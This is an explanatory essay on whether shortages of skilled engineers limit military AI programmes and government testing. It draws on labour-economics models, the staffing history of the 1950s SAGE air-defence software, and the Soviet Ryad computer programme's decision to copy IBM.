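# Shortages of skilled engineers as a limit on military AI and on government testing of AI

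## What a talent bottleneck is

A programme has a talent bottleneck when more skilled people would raise its output and more of anything else would not. Governments often suspect one when they try to build or use advanced computing, because they need engineers to design, program, run and check the systems and have often struggled to hire and keep them. Military AI is the current case. One of the strongest official statements is in *Technical Talent in Government*, a chapter in the 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up to advise on AI and defence. The chapter calls the talent deficit in the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies the greatest impediment to the United States being "AI-ready" by 2025.

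A talent bottleneck exists when a shortage of skilled people currently limits output, so adding more of any other input would not increase it. Calling talent a bottleneck is a stronger claim than saying that an agency has vacancies. An agency can have hundreds of vacancies but be limited by something else, or have none and still lack the people it most needs.

### Who does the work

For a system that finds vehicles in drone video, officers and civilian officials specify which vehicles it must find, in what weather, and how many false alarms an analyst can tolerate. Engineers, most of whom work for contractors, build the system by collecting and labelling video, training a model and connecting it to military networks. Programme managers and contracting officers, who are civil servants or serving officers, buy the system and decide whether the government got what it paid for. Soldiers operate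 it, often alongside a contractor's technicians.

Testers then measure whether the system works as required, in the laboratory and in realistic use. This is called test and evaluation. The testers include civil servants at test ranges, soldiers who act as users, contractors' analysts, and staff of federally funded research and development centres. These centres, such as the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, are private or university-run bodies that do long-term technical work for the government, and their staff are not civil servants.

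The employer matters because a contractor can raise an offer quickly, while an agency has to work within pay scales it did not set. The government also cannot contract out every job. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence warned that agencies relying solely on contractors for digital expertise lose the understanding they need to make sound purchases on their own. In-house capacity is the work that government employees can do without relying on a supplier. Specifying, buying and testing depend on it most.

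Three US offices come up repeatedly in the evidence on military AI:

- CDAO is the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, and also that officer's office. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), a deputy secretary of defense ordered its creation in December 2021, and a later one moved it down a level, under the department's research and engineering chief, in August 2025.
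- DOT&E is the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office oversees weapons testing independently of the armed services.
- GAO, the Government Accountability Office, audits federal agencies for Congress.

Since September 2025, the Defense Department has also used the name Department of War, as a secondary title under an executive order. On 13 November 2026 it renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Audits and staffing figures from before that date use the old name. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that experts were urging the Pentagon to share information about the renamed office, as it had done for CDAO. Outsiders need that information to judge the office's staffing.

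### Shortages, vacancies, mismatches and cuts

*How Do We Know Occupational Labor Shortages Exist?* (Barnow, Trutko and Piatak, 2013) defines a labour shortage as a sustained imbalance in which employers want more workers than are available and willing to work at the prevailing pay and conditions, in a particular place and at a particular time. If current pay attracts 60 qualified test engineers and employers want 100, the shortage is 40. At higher pay, more people would apply and employers would want fewer, so the gap would close.

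A vacancy is only a post that an employer is trying to fill. Some vacancies exist in any healthy market, because people change jobs and replacing them takes time. Barnow and colleagues found no precise line between a tight market and a shortage, and in 2013 the United States did not publish vacancy figures for most occupations, so they could not identify shortages by counting vacancies.

A skill mismatch occurs when enough people hold the right job title but too few have the right skill. Official statistics don't show such gaps. US figures, for example, put all computer programmers into one occupation, while employers look for people who know a particular language or tool. A shortage of engineers who can test machine-learning systems could therefore go unnoticed when there are plenty of programmers. Employers can sometimes fix a mismatch by training people, as the builders of SAGE, the US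 air-defence computer network of the 1950s, had to do when hardly any programmers existed.

A staff cut that a government chose is different from a talent shortage. If an agency abolishes posts or pays people to leave, its output may fall as it would in a shortage, even though there may be plenty of willing candidates. The number of vacancies can even fall, because an abolished post is not vacant. Better pay or more university places would be the wrong remedy.

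A talent bottleneck can also come from poor use of the staff an agency already has. In September 2026, Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, called for the department to use its skilled people much more effectively (Graham, 2026, *'We have to throw technology at the cyber problem,' Pentagon CIO says*). Poor use can make recruiting harder too. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence judged that the biggest obstacle to hiring digital talent, ahead of pay, was the perception, often accurate, that technical staff in government struggle to do meaningful work with modern tools.

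### The dispute over Cold War engineers

In the 1950s, when Americans feared the country was training too few engineers to keep ahead of the Soviet Union, economists argued over what a shortage is. Freeman and Salzman (2018), in *Introduction to "U.S. Engineering in a Global Economy"*, describe the puzzle that followed the launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957. If pay can move freely, rising demand raises pay and higher pay draws in more people, so it is unclear what a lasting shortage could be.

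*A General View of the Technological Professions*, the opening chapter of Blank and Stigler's 1957 book on scientific manpower, gives reasons to doubt claims of a shortage. The number of chemists and engineers had grown 17 times as fast as the labour force over eight decades. Estimates of the number of engineers also differed. For 1950, the professional societies and the Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at about 400,000, and the census put it at 540,000. About 333,000 people entered engineering during the 1940s, but engineering schools produced only 192,100 graduates. Most of the rest learned on the job.

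Blank and Stigler's main test for a shortage was pay. If employers were competing for too few engineers, engineers' pay should have risen faster than other people's. According to Murray Rothbard's account in the Mises Institute's *Science, Technology, and Government*, they found that engineers' salaries had instead fallen since 1939 relative to the earnings of doctors, dentists, lawyers and factory workers.

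Arrow and Capron (1959), in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises*, offered an explanation of how a shortage can last in a working market. Employers raise pay when they cannot fill posts, but they do so gradually, so if demand keeps growing, pay keeps lagging behind the level needed to fill them. The article grew out of a study for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with close ties to the US Air Force. In that study, *An Economic Analysis of the Market for Scientists and Engineers*, Alchian, Arrow and Capron (1958) asked in what sense a shortage can exist at all.

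Arrow (1958), in *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands*, worked out the mathematics for many linked occupations. With a single occupation it reduces to three quantities. Let g be the number of extra engineers that employers want each year at unchanged pay. Let k be the dollars by which employers raise salaries each year for every unfilled post. Let s be the number of unfilled posts that each extra dollar of salary removes, by attracting applicants and discouraging employers. If X is the shortage, then each year it grows by g and shrinks by s × k × X. It stops changing when the two are equal:

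X = g / (k × s)

Suppose demand grows by 1,000 engineers a year, each unfilled post adds $1 a year to salaries, and each extra dollar of salary cuts the shortage by half a post. The shortage climbs towards 2,000 posts and levels off, while salaries end up rising by $2,000 a year. If employers react twice as fast, so that each unfilled post adds $2 a year, the shortage levels off at 1,000 posts. Salaries still end up rising by $2,000 a year, because in Arrow's model the eventual rate of increase depends only on supply and demand, not on how fast employers react. In both cases, pay always stays below the level at which supply would meet demand.

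Both accounts predict that pay rises during a shortage, so a long fall in engineers' relative pay is evidence against a long shortage on either view. They differ over what happens next, because Arrow and Capron think a market can work normally and still leave posts unfilled for years.

Later events have mostly supported the sceptics who doubted that shortages would last. Freeman and Salzman note that the head of the National Science Foundation, the US agency that funds basic research, eventually apologised for alarmist shortage forecasts from the 1980s. They also report that after oil companies raised starting pay for petroleum engineers early this century, graduate numbers began to climb within two or three years. By 2015 they were five times the 2005–06 level, more than the industry was hiring. Even so, a wait of two or three years is long for a weapons programme with a deadline.

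Government pay fits neither account well. If a pay scale is fixed, k is close to zero, and the shortage in Arrow's equation widens by g every year without limit. Pay does not rise to reveal the shortage, and vacancies may not reveal it either, because an agency can stop asking for posts it cannot fill. Barnow and colleagues revive Arrow and Capron's term for this, a "social demand shortage", in which the market clears at low pay but supplies fewer workers than society would like.

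### The scarcest input sets the output

A shortage of engineers, however real, limits a programme only if engineers are what the programme lacks most. The simplest model assumes that every fielded system needs fixed amounts of each input. If a programme has E engineers, C chips and T testers, and each system needs e engineers, c chips and t testers, then

output = the smallest of E/e, C/c and T/t

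If each system needs 5 engineers, 100 chips and 2 testers, a programme with 50 engineers, 600 chips and 10 testers has enough engineers for 10 systems, enough chips for 6 and enough testers for 5. The programme can field only 5 systems because it doesn't have the testers for more.

| Change to the programme | Engineers allow | Chips allow | Testers allow | Systems fielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
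| Twice as many engineers | 20 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Two more testers | 10 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| No testing requirement | 10 | 6 | no limit | 6 |

Doubling the number of engineers would add no systems, because half of the original 50 already had no system to work on. Even if the programme had 20 advertised engineering posts that nobody would take, which would be a true labour shortage, filling them would add no systems. Two more testers would help, but only until the programme ran out of chips.

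Dropping the testing requirement raises output as much as hiring two testers and costs nothing up front, but the programme then fields six systems without assurance, the evidence and argument that a system is safe and reliable enough for its stated use. A government short of testers will always have this option, so a testing bottleneck may weaken testing without ever causing a delay.

Planners have long used fixed proportions to forecast demand for workers, with mixed results. Freeman (1979), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Fixed Coefficient "Manpower Requirements" Model, 1960-1970*, noted that such forecasts had predicted shortages where surpluses followed, largely because forecasters projected the supply of workers badly. Freeman then tested the demand side against census data on 254 occupations. Shifts in the mix of industries, with staffing ratios held fixed, explained much of the change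 in employment over the decade, but employers also responded clearly to pay. The method worked as well as it did because relative pay had changed only moderately. Fixed proportions are therefore a defensible first approximation over a few years, but they become misleading once employers have a strong reason to change how they work.

### When one input can replace another

Employers usually try to work around a shortage. The US National Academies describe laboratories giving engineers' tasks to technicians when engineers are scarce, and hiring less qualified people when they cannot adapt quickly enough.

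In the example, suppose four engineers writing automated tests can do the work of one tester. The programme moves eight of its idle engineers to testing and gains the equivalent of two testers. It now fields six systems without hiring anyone, and chips become the limit. The original "tester shortage" was partly due to how managers had assigned the staff.

Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, usually written σ. In Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, research effort depends on labour L and on compute K, the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that trains and runs AI models:

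effort = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on compute. As σ falls towards zero, the formula approaches the smallest-input model. When σ is above one, a lab can make up for scarce compute with more people, or for scarce people with more compute, and a shortage of either one alone cannot stop progress.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how four AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) changed their mix of compute and staff between 2014 and 2024, as compute grew cheaper relative to salaries. When they measured raw compute, they got 2.58, which means people and chips are good substitutes. When they instead measured how many experiments a lab could run near the scale of its largest models, they got −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which suggests that people and chips are near-perfect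 complements. Both estimates rest on 27 yearly observations and on the assumption that every lab always spent a third as much compute on research as on training. Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which estimate is right. Since the answer is this uncertain for four of the most closely watched AI companies, there is little basis for confidence about a defence ministry.

AI can now substitute for some engineering labour. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that human labour can remain the bottleneck in AI research if AI agents help with some parts of the work and not others. The same applies to a military programme. If coding agents halve the engineers needed per system, output in the example stays the same, as it did when the number of engineers doubled. To raise output, agents would have to take over some of the testing, and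 somebody would have to decide whether to trust them with it.

### What turnover costs

Headcount overstates how many people are doing the job because it includes recruits still in training. Suppose an office has 100 posts and an attrition rate of 20 per cent, meaning that 20 people leave each year and are replaced. If each recruit trains for six months, about 20 × 0.5 = 10 people are in training at any time. At 40 per cent attrition, about 20 are.

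That calculation assumes the agency replaces people instantly. If each post also stays empty for three months during recruitment, 5 posts are vacant at any time at 20 per cent attrition, and 10 at 40 per cent. The office of 100 then has about 85 fully productive staff at the lower rate and 70 at the higher, and the time experienced colleagues spend teaching reduces its capacity further.

The effect of attrition on output depends on which group loses staff. In the example programme, 40 per cent attrition among the 50 engineers leaves 10 of them in training, but the remaining 40 could still support 8 systems, so output stays at 5. The same rate among the 10 testers leaves 2 in training and 8 working, and output drops to 4.

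### Evidence that people are the limit

A labour shortage should change how employers behave. Barnow and colleagues looked for longer and more numerous vacancies, for pay rising faster than in similar occupations, and for employers who advertise more widely, add overtime, relax qualifications, pay bonuses, train their own recruits, contract work out or turn it away. An employer who complains of a shortage but does none of these things is hard to believe. They also interviewed unions and professional associations, because workers sometimes respond that the employer uses its existing staff badly. They found no current shortage in their four case studies, which they carried out during a deep recession. The pay test doesn't apply to a public agency, which does not set its own pay, so the other signs matter more.

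Large national totals are poor evidence of a talent bottleneck. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence compared more than 430,000 open computer science jobs in 2020 with 71,000 new graduates a year. That compares the jobs open at one time, many of them ordinary turnover, with the people who enter the profession each year by one route. Blank and Stigler's figures for the 1940s show how many people can enter by another. Counts of AI staff in the US and Chinese forces have a similar weakness, because they don't measure how many people the work requires.

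Showing that people are the binding constraint also requires evidence of slack in the other inputs, such as idle chips, unspent money, or finished systems waiting for a tester. A case in which staff numbers changed and little else did is stronger evidence. A staff cut that a government made for unrelated reasons is useful because the workload did not cause it. If output or the depth of testing then fell while budgets and chips held steady, people were limiting the work. If neither fell, the agency had spare staff or was using its staff badly.

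The effects of hiring staff are harder to interpret than the effects of cutting them. New staff need training, and the software engineer Frederick Brooks warned that adding people to a late software project makes it later, so a disappointing first year does not rule out a staff shortage as the original problem. Agencies also often bring in new managers and tools along with new recruits, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of hiring. The most convincing evidence of a talent bottleneck would be an agency that bought more chips without fielding more systems, then hired testers under the same managers and rules, and a year or two later was fielding more systems without testing each one less.

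## How the SAGE air defence project found its programmers

SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, was a computer network that the US Air Force built in the 1950s to detect Soviet bombers and direct fighters and missiles against them. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, and the Defense Department was willing to pay whatever it cost to counter the threat, recalls Jacobs (1986) in *The SAGE Air Defense System*. Jacobs ran the project's programming at Lincoln Laboratory, the air defence research centre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Because money was plentiful and there were hardly any trained programmers, SAGE is a good test of whether a shortage of skilled people can hold back a military programme.

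Radars across a region sent their readings over telephone lines to a concrete building called a direction centre. A computer there worked out each aircraft's track and displayed it on operators' consoles. When operators saw an unidentified aircraft, they pointed a light-sensitive gun at it on the screen. The computer then showed the aircraft's height, speed and direction and suggested points where a fighter could meet it. If the aircraft was hostile, the computer helped to choose a weapon and steer it to the target. The system had to respond within seconds at any hour, so each centre had two computers, one ready to take over if the other failed.

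Almost nobody had written programs of the kind SAGE needed. According to *The System Builders* (Baum, 1981), an industry directory listed 1,200 programmers in the United States in 1955, but most of them worked on fairly simple commercial jobs, and experts put the number of seasoned programmers at about 200. The main SAGE program had more than 100,000 instructions, whereas one 1955 recruit remembered large programs as having about 25 and was unnerved to meet a veteran who claimed to have written one of 300. Baum's book is a company history by a long-serving employee of the System Development Corporation (SDC), which took over the SAGE software from Lincoln and published the book.

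Few organisations wanted the job. In O'Reilly's *Software*, a chapter of a book about the SAGE computer, a member of the team that wrote the prototype's programs recalls that IBM answered "No, we sell equipment" and that AT&T also declined. Lincoln agreed to write the first version, but MIT would not commit to years of changes and maintenance at every site. In April 1955 the RAND Corporation agreed to take on the work. Baum thinks the most compelling reason for choosing RAND was that it employed about 25 experienced programmers, more than a tenth of the country's total. Jacobs says RAND was chosen because it was already training air defence crews for the Air Force and knew how air defence worked. Jacobs's reason probably counted for more, since 25 programmers could not have staffed the project. By 1956 the division doing this work was larger than the rest of RAND, and RAND turned it into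 SDC, a separate nonprofit company.

Estimates of how many programmers SAGE needed kept rising. Wesley Melahn, who managed SAGE programming at SDC, remembered early estimates of about 100. Jacobs's group projected that over 200 new programmers would be needed, shared among Lincoln, RAND, the Air Force and three contractors. By 1959 SDC alone had more than 800. About half installed and maintained the programs at the sites, and the other half revised them at headquarters in Santa Monica, California. Much of the growth therefore came from work that continued long after the first version was running.

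### Turning novices into programmers

SDC could not fill hundreds of posts from a pool of 200 experienced programmers, so it hired people who had never programmed. When Harold Willson took charge of recruitment in February 1956, managers expected to hire up to 200 people. Over the next five years his staff hired about 7,000, including programmers, psychologists, trainers and support staff.

Recruiters advertised in newspapers, in trade journals and on the radio, and travelled from city to city. They usually spent three days in each city and worked from early morning to midnight. Candidates took two psychological tests, one of mental abilities and one of temperament. The recruiters explained the work to those who passed, asked whether it interested them, and made offers to the most promising on the spot or by telex. In the first half of 1959, SDC held 2,850 interviews for professional posts,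 made 700 offers and hired 500 people.

Programming skill was scarce, but these figures suggest that SDC had little trouble finding people it could train. Seven in ten of those who received an offer accepted it. SDC advertised nationwide and trained its own recruits, as employers do in a shortage, but it needed to pay programmer trainees with no experience only $350 a month to start, about the same as in most entry-level jobs at the time.

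It is less clear that the tests picked the right people. SDC's researchers judged them reasonable predictors of success, but the historians Ensmenger and Aspray report in *Software as Labor Process* that a review of 1950s research on selecting programmers found only traits useful in any office job, such as logical thinking and attention to detail. In 1962, Sweetland at RAND was still trying to develop criteria for choosing trainees (*Factors in Selecting and Training Programmers*). Formal qualifications mattered less than managers had expected. SDC found that trainees without degrees did as well in its courses as graduates. Jacobs had thought that only engineers could become expert programmers, but there weren't enough engineers, so Lincoln also took people from fields such as music and psychology, and was surprised to get almost as many competent programmers that way.

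At first, IBM taught recruits to program the SAGE computer in an eight-week course. It expected to train 213 people, but Jacobs reports that more than 500 had taken the course by the time it ended. In January 1957 SDC added eight weeks on the SAGE programs, and by the middle of that year it taught the full sixteen weeks. Each day students had six hours of lectures and two hours of supervised study, plus plenty of homework. By the end of the second week they were running simple programs on the computer.

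Ensmenger and Aspray quote an SDC manager who said that all the computer manufacturers together could provide an estimated 2,500 student weeks of teaching a year in 1954, and that three years later SDC gave its own staff more than 10,000 in a comparable period. At sixteen weeks each, 10,000 student weeks would train about 625 people, which is in line with the 700 programmers SDC had in 1958.

The same arithmetic makes it doubtful that SDC trained 7,000 programmers and systems analysts between 1956 and 1961, as Ensmenger and Aspray state. That would have taken 112,000 student weeks, or more than twice the 1957 rate for five years. They may have read Baum's total for all hires as a count of programmers. James Wong, who worked on the SAGE software, put the number of programmers trained at over 2,000 in *Vigilance and Vacuum Tubes* (1998), the Computer Museum History Center's transcript of a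 public lecture. Veterans whom Baum quotes put it at 3,000.

A sixteen-week course does not prepare anyone to write a program of 100,000 instructions. *Production of Large Computer Programs* (Benington, 1983) describes the support programs that Lincoln's engineers built to make the work manageable. One let programmers refer to shared data by name, without knowing where the computer stored it. Another let them test their own part of the program inside the machine. By 1955 these support programs had about 40,000 instructions, and Jacobs recalls much argument over whether to spend time on them instead of on the main program. SDC later split the work into stages, from analysis and design to testing and adapting the program to each site, and gave each stage its own specialists, so a beginner had to learn only one part of the job.

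Later SAGE sites took far fewer programmers to install. Baum says that the first site, McGuire Air Force Base in New Jersey, took 100 programmers, the next took 40, and later ones took 15. Wong, who led a team at McGuire, remembered 70 programmers there, but gave the same numbers for the later sites. The programmers got better at the job, but that was only part of the reason. At McGuire they had to test new hardware, software and procedures at the same time, and by the later sites they had already found many of the faults. They could also enter each site's geography and weapons with simple commands, without rewriting the program. Once a site was running, eight programmers and four training specialists stayed to look after it.

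### A fifth or an eighth of the world's programmers

Writers often describe the size of SAGE by its share of the world's programmers, but they disagree about the share. Dr. Dobb's' *History of Computing #1* puts it at 20 per cent in 1953. The date can't be right, because RAND took on the work only in 1955 and SDC reached 800 programmers in 1959. At the Computer Museum History Center in 1998, the historian Paul Edwards also put the share at about 20 per cent, "by some estimates", but for the peak of 800 programmers. *The Air Force Goes Digital*, an undergraduate thesis (Rozee, 2015), gives one in eight for the mid-1950s and cites a book by Edwards.

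Both figures could be roughly right for different years. At the end of 1955, RAND had about 75 people developing SAGE at Lincoln, and Lincoln had fewer than 100 programmers of its own. That makes at most 175, or about 15 per cent of the 1,200 American programmers in the 1955 directory, which is close to an eighth. The 20 per cent figure is harder to check because none of these writers gives a world total. If 800 programmers were a fifth of it, there were only 4,000 worldwide. Neither figure means that SAGE took programmers from other employers, because the project had trained most of them itself.

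### Why trained programmers left

By 1958 SDC was losing 20 per cent of its data-processing staff a year. Baum also reports that half of programmer trainees had left after four years and that only 30 per cent remained after seven. If the same share left every year, both trainee figures imply an annual loss of about 16 per cent (0.84⁴ ≈ 0.5 and 0.84⁷ ≈ 0.3). The 20 per cent figure may be higher because it describes a bad year, or a wider group than the trainees.

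Trainees were about as likely to leave after their fourth year as before it, so SDC could not count on keeping a stable core of programmers. With 800 programmers, annual turnover of 16 per cent meant replacing about 130 people a year. Training each replacement for sixteen weeks took about 2,000 student weeks in total, most of what all the computer manufacturers together could provide in 1954. Some of those who left had written key programs without documenting them.

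People who left SDC mentioned money more often than anything else. William Biel, SDC's vice president, recalled giving trainees good raises every six months, but within Air Force salary guidelines, much as federal pay scales limit agencies today. By the end of their second year, programmers could double their salary by moving to a company such as Northrop or Litton. Management's choices also contributed to the pay gap and the attrition. Melvin Kappler, SDC's first president, saw the company as "a university for programmers", so its policy was not to match higher offers or resist other firms' recruiting.

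Higher pay alone might not have kept SDC's programmers, because the work had also become duller. By 1958 most of it consisted of modifying and correcting the programs and installing them at new sites. Narrow specialisation had made beginners useful quickly, but it now gave them little chance to do anything else. An SDC survey found that programmers who left had not expected varied work or promotion if they stayed. Ensmenger and Aspray note that programmers on smaller commercial projects often took part in every stage of the work and found it more satisfying.

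By the end of 1960 SDC had 3,500 employees and 4,000 former employees across all occupations, and by 1963 it had 4,300 and 6,000. Many of the programmers who left went on to run data-processing departments or start their own companies. Benington thought there was a good chance of finding a SAGE veteran on any large data-processing project of the 1970s. SDC also rehired former employees, who made up a substantial proportion of its experienced hires. The Air Force lost trained staff, but the computer industry gained people whom universities were producing in far smaller numbers than it needed. The shortage still continued. According to a 1967 study quoted by Ensmenger and Aspray, the United States had 100,000 programmers and an immediate need for at least 50,000 more.

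### What delayed SAGE

In 1956 Jacobs and Melahn, two of the managers, concluded that the first SAGE program would be about a year late, and Jacobs had to tell the Air Force's project office. Benington, another manager, also gives a delay of about a year. Baum writes that SDC's novices produced the SAGE programs "on schedule and with few hitches", but that description fits the later versions better, because they reached dozens of sites with delays of at most several weeks.

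The shortage of programmers caused part of the delay. Jacobs says that training them and writing the program took considerably longer than the team had expected. The computer equipment arrived at McGuire in June 1956, two years before the site began operating, as one would expect if the limit was people rather than machines. However, the computer was not idle for all of that time, and hiring more programmers would not have removed the whole delay.

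One reason is that the programmers were short of computer time. Wong said that those who wanted to be present when their programs ran at Lincoln had to work between midnight and dawn. At McGuire they shared the machine with IBM, Burroughs and RCA. The specifications were also vague and incomplete, and hard to get hold of because they were classified. Wong recalled that at one stage all the programmers were in one room trying to settle what the specifications meant, leaving nobody at the office to write programs.

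The computer was also too small for what the Air Force wanted. The program had to repeat its cycle about every 17 seconds, and Jacobs's team found that it could not track the planned number of aircraft in that time. They rewrote some sections and dropped some functions. Other parts of SAGE were late too, including the equipment that processed radar signals before they reached the computer. Jacobs remembers that the project office was somewhat relieved to hear of the software delay, because it would hide delays elsewhere.

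Design decisions mattered too. Lincoln had a working prototype program of 35,000 instructions, then went straight to writing a new one of more than 100,000. Benington calls this the project's biggest mistake and estimates that growing the prototype step by step would have halved the cost of the software. An editor's note to the same paper attributes the year's delay to the decision to build the support programs first. If so, the shortage of programmers caused some of the delay indirectly, since an experienced team might have needed fewer support programs.

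The scarcity of programmers can have added little directly to SAGE's total cost. Benington put the cost of programming at about $55 an instruction, when others in the field were aiming for less than $1. Baum counts just over a million instructions, including training and support programs, so the total at that rate would be about $55 million. That is less than 2 per cent of $4 billion, the lowest estimate of SAGE's cost that Edwards gave at the Computer Museum History Center. The calculation leaves out years of maintenance.

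Most of the technical work on SAGE also stayed outside the government. For nearly twenty years the Air Force had a unit of about 50 officers and men at SDC to advise on the programs, alongside as many as 800 SDC programmers. A shortage of programmers only partly explains this arrangement, because Lincoln and RAND both handed the work on when it no longer suited a research organisation. According to Murphy (1972), *The Early History of the MITRE Corporation*, MIT also wanted to hand on the engineering of SAGE, but the Air Force trusted only the Lincoln engineers to finish it, and no company would sponsor a new organisation for them. In 1958 MIT therefore arranged for the creation of another nonprofit, MITRE.

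### What more programmers could not have fixed

The first SAGE site opened in June 1958, eight months after the launch of Sputnik drew attention to the threat of missiles. Baum accepts that SAGE was built to track bombers and could do nothing about missiles. Dr. Dobb's dates the last site to 1962, by which time missiles had become the main threat. Without the year's delay, SAGE would have had only a little longer to defend against bombers before that happened.

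It might not have worked well against bombers either. Les Earnest, an engineer who joined Lincoln to work on SAGE's weapons, told the Computer Museum History Center that he once asked a radar specialist what would happen if an enemy jammed the radars. The specialist answered, "we shut down". Edwards said that many of the system's tests had been fudged to make it look as if it would work. The sites ran for years and no enemy ever tested them, so Rozee goes too far in concluding that SAGE never worked. But Earnest's criticisms are hard to dismiss because they concern basic features of the system. The Air Force never required SAGE to be able to stop a bomber attack of any particular size. It put many of the direction centres on bomber bases, which an attacker would have hit first. MIT had recommended burying them, but the Pentagon decided that would cost too much.

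## State computing programmes in the Soviet Union, Japan, Britain and the United States

The contractors that built SAGE dealt with a shortage of programmers by training beginners. Governments that later started large computing programmes looked for quicker ways to get skilled work done. The Soviet Union copied an American computer so that it could use programs already written abroad. Japan borrowed researchers from its electronics companies. Britain and the United States paid companies and universities, which had to find their own staff.

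### Why the Soviet Union copied IBM

In the mid-1960s Soviet factories were making, or preparing to make, more than a dozen models of computer, most of which could not run each other's programs. Users had to write much of their own software, which was of little use to anyone else, even people with the same model, according to the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973). IBM had announced System/360, a family of large and small computers that could all run the same programs. The Soviet economic plan for 1966 called for a similar family, known as Ryad ("row") and later as the Unified System. A government decree of December 1967 set a target of 24,300 computers by 1975, with 40 new factories and 56 rebuilt ones, according to *Production of Computing Technology in USSR* (Bodrova, Kalinov and Krasivskaya, 2026), which draws on declassified archives.

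In January 1967 a commission under the mathematician Anatoly Dorodnitsyn recommended that Ryad adopt the architecture of IBM's System/360, the instructions and data formats that programs rely on. This would let Ryad run software that IBM had already produced, according to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*. Dorodnitsyn later told officials that the Soviet stock of software in 1969 matched the American stock of about 1960. V.K. Levin, Ryad's deputy chief designer, recalls in the museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)* that nobody in the country was seriously trying to write a full set of system software.

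That work needed a great many programmers. The hardest part was the operating system, which runs the machine and shares it among programs. IBM's operating systems had taken thousands of person-years, more than the hardware, according to Malinovsky's *Pioneers of Soviet Computing* (2010). A Soviet computer that used the same instructions could run these systems, along with applications written for IBM machines. The Soviet Union would benefit from that work without having to employ the people who did it. In the smallest-input model, copying would reduce the number of programmers needed for each system.

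### The case against copying

In October 1967 Bashir Rameev and Viktor Glushkov, two leading Soviet computer scientists, wrote to the Ministry of the Radio Industry to object to copying IBM's System/360. They argued that it was already ageing and would be obsolete in the 1970s, and that copying it would make no use of what Soviet designers had learned. Rameev had a personal stake, because his team in Penza had designed the Ural computers, including a partly compatible family that Malinovsky says it conceived independently of IBM.

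Malinovsky, a Soviet computer designer who admired Rameev, thinks an improved Ural would have been a better basis for Ryad. He accepts that the Ural had little software but expects that the gap would have closed as more people used the machine. This expectation is the weakest part of his argument, because Soviet users had been writing programs for years without building up a common stock.

The charge that copying kept the country behind has more support. Malinovsky reproduces Rameev's 1991 study of the 13,613 general-purpose computers in the Soviet Union at the start of 1989. A quarter were a single Ryad model that went into production in 1974 and matched an IBM machine of 1965. Other Ryad models appeared one to seven years after their IBM equivalents. However, the gap was already wide before the first Ryad existed. Bodrova and colleagues report that in 1968 the United States made 22 times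 as many computers as the Soviet Union and had 65 times as much computing power.

Copying also made the designers less willing to try anything that IBM had not done. In *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part II)*, Levin defends the decision to copy IBM but admits that his old institute showed no interest in linking Ryad machines to Soviet minicomputers, because this did not fit the pattern of adapting IBM software. Other institutes built such systems, and Levin thinks they made much better networks.

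### The choice between IBM and ICL

Writers disagree about when the Soviet government decided to copy IBM. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, notes that the official history gives December 1969, although a senior Soviet official had leaked the decision at least five years earlier. By December 1969 the government had already decided to follow a foreign design and was choosing which one. The American embargo ruled out help from IBM. The British company ICL was offering its System 4, which closely resembled IBM's System/360, with full documentation and training.

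Malinovsky prints Rameev's notes from the ministry's meeting that month. M.K. Sulim, the deputy minister responsible for computers, estimated that mastering IBM's operating system would take 2,200 person-years and 700 workers, or a little over three years. Dorodnitsyn now favoured ICL and put the time at four years or more. Sergei Lebedev, the country's best-known computer designer, said that Soviet programmers would get better training by working with the British.

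Supporters of IBM replied that changing course would delay the work by a year or more, that East Germany was already far along with an IBM-compatible machine, and that the Soviet Union could not buy 150 British computers at once. The minister ruled against ICL. Sulim resigned as deputy minister, and Rameev gave up his post on Ryad.

Malinovsky presents this as a turning point. Levin says it mattered little because the systems were so similar, and that the quarrel was largely personal. Levin is probably right about the hardware, but only the ICL offer came with people who knew the software, and the Soviet Union chose to get the programs without them. In *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, Goodman (1979) distinguishes a product from the know-how needed to design, build, maintain and use it, and notes that know-how spreads best through personal contact.

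### What copying asked of Soviet programmers

Copying IBM's software still required programmers. Levin's colleagues from the pilot project had too narrow a range of skills, so the new Moscow institute in charge of Ryad hired many graduates from two of the city's universities. Levin calls this "the decisive factor" in adopting the System/360 software. From 1970 the institute could send programmers to East Germany to practise on a single IBM computer. It got its own System/360, second-hand, only in 1971.

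The work took about as long as the pessimists had said. One designer at the 1969 meeting had expected the smaller of IBM's two operating systems to be working by 1971. According to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's history, both reached customers from 1973, four years after the meeting. Meanwhile the radio ministry shipped computers without software. Bodrova and colleagues found that six of the smaller Soviet-built Ryad machines that organisations under the instrument-making ministry received in 1972 did not go into operation that year. Another stood unused at the Academy of Sciences' space research institute. These idle machines suggest that the limit was a shortage of software, and so of programmers.

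Every organisation that bought a Ryad would also need its own programmers. The Soviet Union planned to train about 160,000 computer specialists between 1971 and 1975, including 50,000 systems analysts. The CIA compared this with American practice, in which each System/360 needed three programmers at the user's site, and the manufacturer needed one more for every three machines. At that rate 15,000 machines would need 50,000 programmers, so the plan would have supplied enough people if carried out.

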